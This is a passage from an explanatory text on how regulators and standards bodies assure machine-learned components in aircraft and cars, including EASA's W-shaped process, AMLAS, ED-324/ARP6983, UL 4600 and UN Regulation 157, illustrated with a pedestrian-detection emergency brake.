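The programme made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Such rapid changes would have been very hard to justify if safety had depended on each new agent being correct. But 21 flights provide little evidence about the agents. Even if the pilots had never intervened, the rule of three would still allow for intervention being needed on up to one flight in seven. The pilots could also see the other aircraft for themselves, and an aircraft without a crew would need another independent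 source of that information.

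## How are standards and regulators changing the process?

The emergency brake's monitor gets its inputs from the pedestrian detector, so the detector needs its own safety evidence. Since 2019, aviation regulators and standards bodies have been working out what that evidence should be, and the car industry now has three documents that supplement ISO 26262. Most of this work keeps the V-model for the whole aircraft or car and adds steps for the component that learns.

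### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA and the flight-software company Daedalean designed the W-shaped process in a joint project that ended in March 2020. The process has two V-shaped stages. In the first, engineers turn requirements into data, train a network on the data and verify the result. In the second, they convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again there.

EASA calls this work learning assurance. It should give adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the component performs at the required level, even on inputs it has not met before. Cima and colleagues list the steps, which a team could apply to the pedestrian detector like this:

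| Step | For the pedestrian detector | What it replaces in the V |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the learned component | Turn the 30 m requirement into limits on misses and false alarms in each scenario, and into requirements for the images | Unit specification |
| Data management | Collect and label the images, then divide them into separate sets | Detailed design, which tells a programmer what to build |
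| Learning process management | Choose the candidate network types, the error measures and the training software | Design decisions and coding rules |
| Training | Train several networks and select one | Programming |
| Learning process verification | Test the selected network on unseen images and study its failures | Unit tests and part of the code review |
| Model implementation | Convert the network to run on the car's processor | Compilation |
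| Verification on the target hardware | Repeat the tests on that processor, and measure time and memory use | Unit tests on the final code, and integration tests |
| Independent check of data and learning | Confirm that the data met the requirements and that the team used them correctly | Trace links and coverage analysis |

Engineers still set requirements for the whole system and test the finished system against them in the traditional way.

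In the data management step, the team divides its labelled images into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate networks, and a test set that it doesn't use until it has chosen a network. "Validation" here has little to do with validation in the V-model. Cima and colleagues warn that testing several networks on the test set can invalidate the guarantees that set is supposed to provide.

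A simple formula shows why. EASA expects companies to put a number on how well a network generalises, which means how much worse it could be on new inputs of the same kind. If the team tries k networks on n independent test images of pedestrians, then with 95% confidence no network's true miss rate is higher than its measured rate by more than

ε = √(ln(k/0.05) / (2n))

With 10,000 images and one network, ε is about 1.2 percentage points. If the team tries 20 networks and keeps the best, ε rises to 1.7 points, so a team that reports the result as if it had tried only one understates ε. Getting ε down to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million images, even for one network. Tighter formulas exist for rare errors, but all of them assume that the test images come from the same conditions as those on the road, so the team couldn't use them to discover that it had forgotten wheelchair users.

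The second V is necessary because the conversion changes the network. A small processor may store each weight as a whole number of steps instead of a precise decimal. If the weights run from −1 to 1 and the processor allows 127 steps on each side of zero, a weight of 0.3 becomes 38 steps, or 0.2992. One such change hardly matters, but millions of them can shift a score across a threshold. Speed matters too, because a detector that takes 60 milliseconds per image can't keep up with a camera that delivers one every 50. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, testing the software and hardware separately can't show that the converted network still behaves like the trained one. Engineers have to check this on the combined system.

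EASA prefers companies to rely as little as possible on the training software. If a team can show from the finished network's behaviour that the network meets the requirements, the team needs less proof that the training software works correctly. This is sensible because training can give different results from one run to the next.

EASA's W-shaped process has no real replacement for tracing the implementation back to the requirements. EASA asks for explanations that developers and users can understand and, where full insight isn't possible, expects further safety measures, which could include a runtime monitor. The process therefore replaces code review mostly with statistics and careful records.

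Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that EASA sets objectives but gives no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. Two companies could therefore do very different amounts of work and both record that their data are complete.

### AMLAS

Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS in 2021 as a method for building the safety case of a learned component. It has six stages, and each one produces evidence and a part of the argument:

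1. In safety assurance scoping, the team describes the vehicle, its operating conditions and the hazards to which the detector contributes.
2. For the safety requirements, it translates "report a pedestrian at 30 m" into measurable performance, such as a maximum miss rate, and into robustness, such as coping with every posture and every kind of daylight in the domain.
3. For data management, it sets requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the images, and justifies them.
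4. For model learning, it trains the network and records why it chose that design.
5. For model verification, engineers who are independent of the developers test the network on data the developers have not seen.
6. For model deployment, the team integrates the network, checks that the earlier assumptions hold in the car, and plans for wrong outputs.

The stages of AMLAS closely resemble those of the W, but a company following the W shows a regulator that it has met a set of objectives, while a company using AMLAS has to explain why its work is enough for this particular car. If the data set contains 5,000 images of wheelchair users, the company can easily show that 5,000 were required. Under AMLAS it also has to justify that number, and a critic can challenge the justification.

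The W-shaped process has an advantage over AMLAS because aviation objectives become stricter as the possible harm grows. AMLAS has no integrity levels of its own, so the developer and the assessor have to decide how much evidence is enough. The two methods can work together, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the group drafting aviation's new standard drew on AMLAS. Both methods were designed around supervised learning, and York's later AMLAS-RL extends AMLAS to reinforcement learning.

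Markus Borg and colleagues, who had run the workshops with Swedish carmakers, published a complete AMLAS safety case in 2023 for a pedestrian emergency brake much like the one in this example. Their brake ran only in a simulator, under deliberately simple conditions. This is good evidence that a small team can carry out all six stages, but the hard part of a real project would be covering a much larger operational design domain.

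### ED-324/ARP6983

Aircraft makers sell worldwide, so they want one standard that both Europe and the United States accept, as both accept DO-178C for ordinary software. In 2019, EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation, and its American counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee to write one for machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) predicts that regulators will recognise the standard as a means of compliance with the coming European rules.

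SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (August 2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a first issue of the standard that covers only models trained by supervised learning that no longer change in operation. The component can need assurance level C at most, so a company has to analyse the hazards before it knows whether it can use the standard. Components that need level A or B are excluded.

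In aviation, level C covers failures that noticeably reduce safety margins, add to the crew's workload or perhaps cause injuries. Failures that could kill people belong to levels A and B. The draft covers uncrewed aircraft, but many of the functions they would need to fly autonomously among other traffic are likely to require level A or B.

A designer may be able to work around the limit, because existing aviation practice can allow a lower level for one of two independent parts if the other meets the highest level. A learned controller at level C might then fly supervised by a conventional monitor at level A, much like the Simplex architecture. The designer would have to prove that the two parts are independent. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA won't lower a learned component's level merely because it is a small part of a larger system.

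The draft defines a machine learning constituent as one or more models together with the data processing they need. For the emergency brake, this would include the network and the few lines of code that turn its boxes into a distance and a yes or no. It would therefore also include the probability threshold, which matters as much as the weights in determining whether the car brakes. Everything outside the constituent stays under the old standards.

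The draft also addresses a problem with ISO 26262, under which a detector that is wrong on 100 of 100,000 test images leaves a hundred failures to assess. In the presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct or incorrect, and equate safety with performance at agreed thresholds. If the requirement allows an error rate of 0.1%, the detector is correct. This makes approval possible, but whoever chose the 0.1% has to justify it from the hazard analysis, including the likelihood that a detector that misses someone in one image will miss them again in the next.

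Reaching agreement has been slow. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. In December 2026, the working group's EUROCAE web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. It also listed a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, due by 30 June 2027. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue, which is probably much further away because the study only has to identify the gaps.

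### EASA's proposed rules

EASA had worried that the standard might not arrive in time to support the agency's own rules. On 10 November 2025 the agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for the trustworthiness of AI in aviation.

The proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with them (Level 2). These levels describe the human role and are separate from the integrity levels. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal applies to supervised and unsupervised learning and EASA intends to add reinforcement learning and generative AI later.

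Self-supervised learning seems to count as unsupervised learning under guidance that EASA drafted in 2021. The guidance defined unsupervised learning as a method for cases without a labelled data set, in which a cost function measures how far off the network is. Learning to fill in hidden squares of an image fits that definition. The fine-tuning that follows uses labels, so it counts as supervised learning.

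EASA's proposal would allow both stages of training for a detector built on a pretrained network, but the standard that companies expect to use for compliance covers only the supervised stage. An assessor could treat the pretrained weights as a starting point, like random initial weights, and judge the finished detector. This is practical, but it exempts most of the training data from the checks that the W-shaped process relies on. The assessor could instead require the pretraining data to meet the same objectives, but nobody could show this for a million hours of internet video. Until regulators choose, a company has a good reason to train its first certified networks entirely on labelled data.

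Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that as of September, EASA had published neither its responses nor a second proposal, which will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

On 3 June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its Concept Paper, which contains its provisional guidance. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules and logic) and Level 3, or advanced automation, where the person using the system may be far away or absent. It is the first EASA guidance to cover a learned policy with nobody on board to overrule it, the combination that matters most for autonomous aircraft. Comments were due by 12 August, and the guidance remains a draft.

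The products now closest to use are more modest. Ryan describes one finalist in an EASA competition, a cockpit system that organises information and compares options for the crew but leaves the decision to the pilot. A pilot provides some protection, but EASA (2026) warned in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person also needs training, alerts, and a realistic chance to step in.

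### Collins Aerospace and the FAA

The FAA began with individual products, unlike European regulators, who began with general rules. It asks companies to propose simple uses of machine learning and settles the new questions case by case in a document called an issue paper.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe the leading example. Collins makes a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, and it replaced the function's slow conventional algorithm with a compact neural network. The function is at level D because it only gives advice, which is why Collins and the FAA chose it.

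Collins submitted a description of the network and its operational design domain, the origin of the training data, the training procedure and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording the method. The network got no concessions for being only one part of a larger system.

The case shows that a regulator can accept a neural network without waiting for a new standard, but it avoided several of the hardest problems. DO-178C requires no structural coverage at level D, so nobody had to decide what coverage means for a network. The older algorithm could also calculate a reference answer for any combination of inputs, which gave Collins something close to a complete specification, but no such algorithm exists for recognising pedestrians.

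The FAA's experience has also led it to think that the draft standard concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the network installed in the aircraft. It wants requirements and evidence for six properties of the finished model: its precision on the available data, its behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain, its expected error in use, the statistical confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of the data used to develop it.

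The criticism is reasonable, because a well-documented process can still produce a bad detector. But checking the last of the six properties still requires looking at the process. If both the training and test data lack wheelchair users, a test of the finished network can't reveal the gap, so someone has to examine how the team decided what data to collect. If the two regulators fail to agree, companies will have to prove the same network safe twice, and Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the cost would keep some useful systems out of aircraft.

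### ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a programming error. A detector that misses a wheelchair user because its training data included none has not malfunctioned in this sense, since it is applying its learned weights correctly.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from functions that work as built but aren't good enough, and from foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while using an assistance system. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as a low sun, that expose a weakness. They sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They improve the function or restrict its use to address known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones in simulation and on the road until few new problems turn up.

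Nobody can count unknown scenarios directly, but a method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's gives a rough estimate. Suppose test drives produce 1,000 events in which some condition confused the detector, and 20 of those conditions occurred only once. The estimated share of future events that will involve a condition nobody has seen is

20 / 1,000 = 2%

If that share falls to 0.5% over the next 1,000 events, the search is making progress. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles the test drives, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the unseen conditions are.

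ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both earlier standards to AI in road vehicles. It is the car industry's closest equivalent to the W. It covers safety requirements for learned components, the quality of data sets, protective designs, testing, monitoring in use and the argument that ties the evidence together. It concentrates on machine learning in general, not the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", needs less agreement than a full standard, so ISO can publish it faster.

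UL 4600, which Philip Koopman helped write, appeared in the United States in 2020 and covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires an independently assessed safety case for the whole vehicle, including maintenance, remote staff and how the company handles incidents. It lists many things that developers might forget, but sets no minimum performance and prescribes no specific tests.

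Its most useful addition for learned systems is the safety performance indicator, a measurement that can prove a claim in the safety case wrong. Suppose the emergency brake's safety case claims that the detector misses a pedestrian in six successive images no more than once in a million approaches. The cars can record every pedestrian whom the detector finds late, along with the earlier images in which it should have found them. If six successive misses occur once in 5,000 approaches, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. The team can learn this long before it would show up in crash statistics. The indicator will not count anyone whom the detector never finds, unless another sensor detects them.

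### UN rules on automated driving

These car standards are voluntary in most countries, but United Nations vehicle regulations bind manufacturers in the countries that apply them. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without constant driver supervision. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes.

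The regulation compares the system with a competent driver instead of inspecting how developers trained it. Its guidance describes a driver who, when another car cuts in ahead, takes 0.4 seconds to notice the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 15 m/s, the driver's car travels about 17 m in that time. If such a driver could avoid the collision, the automated system should too. An assessor can test this on a track, whether the system contains written code, a supervised network or a reinforcement learning policy.

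A motorway has fewer kinds of road user than a city street, so a list of manoeuvres covers more of what can happen there. The UN's vehicle forum has been preparing a broader regulation for automated driving in general, and scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. The drafts combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a review of its safety case, tests on tracks and public roads, and reports from vehicles in use. UN vehicle regulations usually take at least six months to come into force after a vote, so this one could hardly apply before 2027.

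### Which learning methods qualify, and at what level?

| Document | Position in December 2026 | Learning methods | Integrity levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Draft | Supervised, with a frozen model | C and D |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Supervised and unsupervised | EASA initially excludes A and B |
| FAA issue paper for Collins | Approved | One frozen network | D |
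| AMLAS | Published 2021 | Supervised | None of its own |
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | Any | None of its own |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | Machine learning in general | Uses those of ISO 26262 |
| UL 4600 | Published 2020, revised since | Any | The developer must justify the rigour |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | Any | None |

The aviation documents allow few methods, and only at low levels, but give each a fairly definite list of objectives. The documents for cars allow almost any method, including a reinforcement learning policy in sole control of the brakes, but the manufacturer must argue that the result is safe. This difference partly reflects the two industries' habits. Airlines lose little by waiting because conventional software and trained pilots are already very safe, whereas a driverless car for city streets needs a learned component to recognise people.

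The approval route for reinforcement learning in aviation is still mostly a plan. Developers can read EASA's draft guidance and discuss a project with the regulator, but they have no finished standard to follow. Developers who use reinforcement learning in cars can comply with every applicable document in the table, but none of these documents specifies how to check a reward function or how much a simulator may differ from the road.

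### Does compliance predict safety?

Nobody has shown that following these standards makes systems safer. The newest documents are too recent to have a track record, and even after decades of use, it is unclear how much of aviation's safety is due to DO-178C and its predecessors. Data from cars doesn't settle the question either, because only Waymo has driven far enough without a driver for its rate of injury crashes to be measured with any precision, and we can't tell from one company's record which of its practices mattered.

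Evidence from small demonstrations is mixed. The York team found a fault in its simulated delivery vehicle by following AMLAS-RL, but no stage of the method prevented the team from leaving the energy limit out of the reward.

The restriction to levels C and D could eventually produce better evidence. Aircraft designers usually allow a level C failure no more than once in 100,000 flight hours. They don't apply that figure to errors in ordinary software, but it is a natural benchmark for a component whose requirements already include an error rate. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without a failure would support that rate. A hundred airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would accumulate those hours in one year. At level A, where the limit is one failure in a billion hours, the same fleet would need 10,000 years.

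Regulators could therefore compare companies' predicted error rates for the first approved networks with the rates recorded in service. EASA already wants learned systems to record data for safety monitoring and accident investigation. If the predictions prove accurate for several networks from different companies, the results would be the first direct evidence that learning assurance works, and a reason to consider level B. If networks that passed every objective fail ten times as often as predicted, the records should help engineers determine whether the problem was in the data requirements, the test set or the conversion to the aircraft's hardware.
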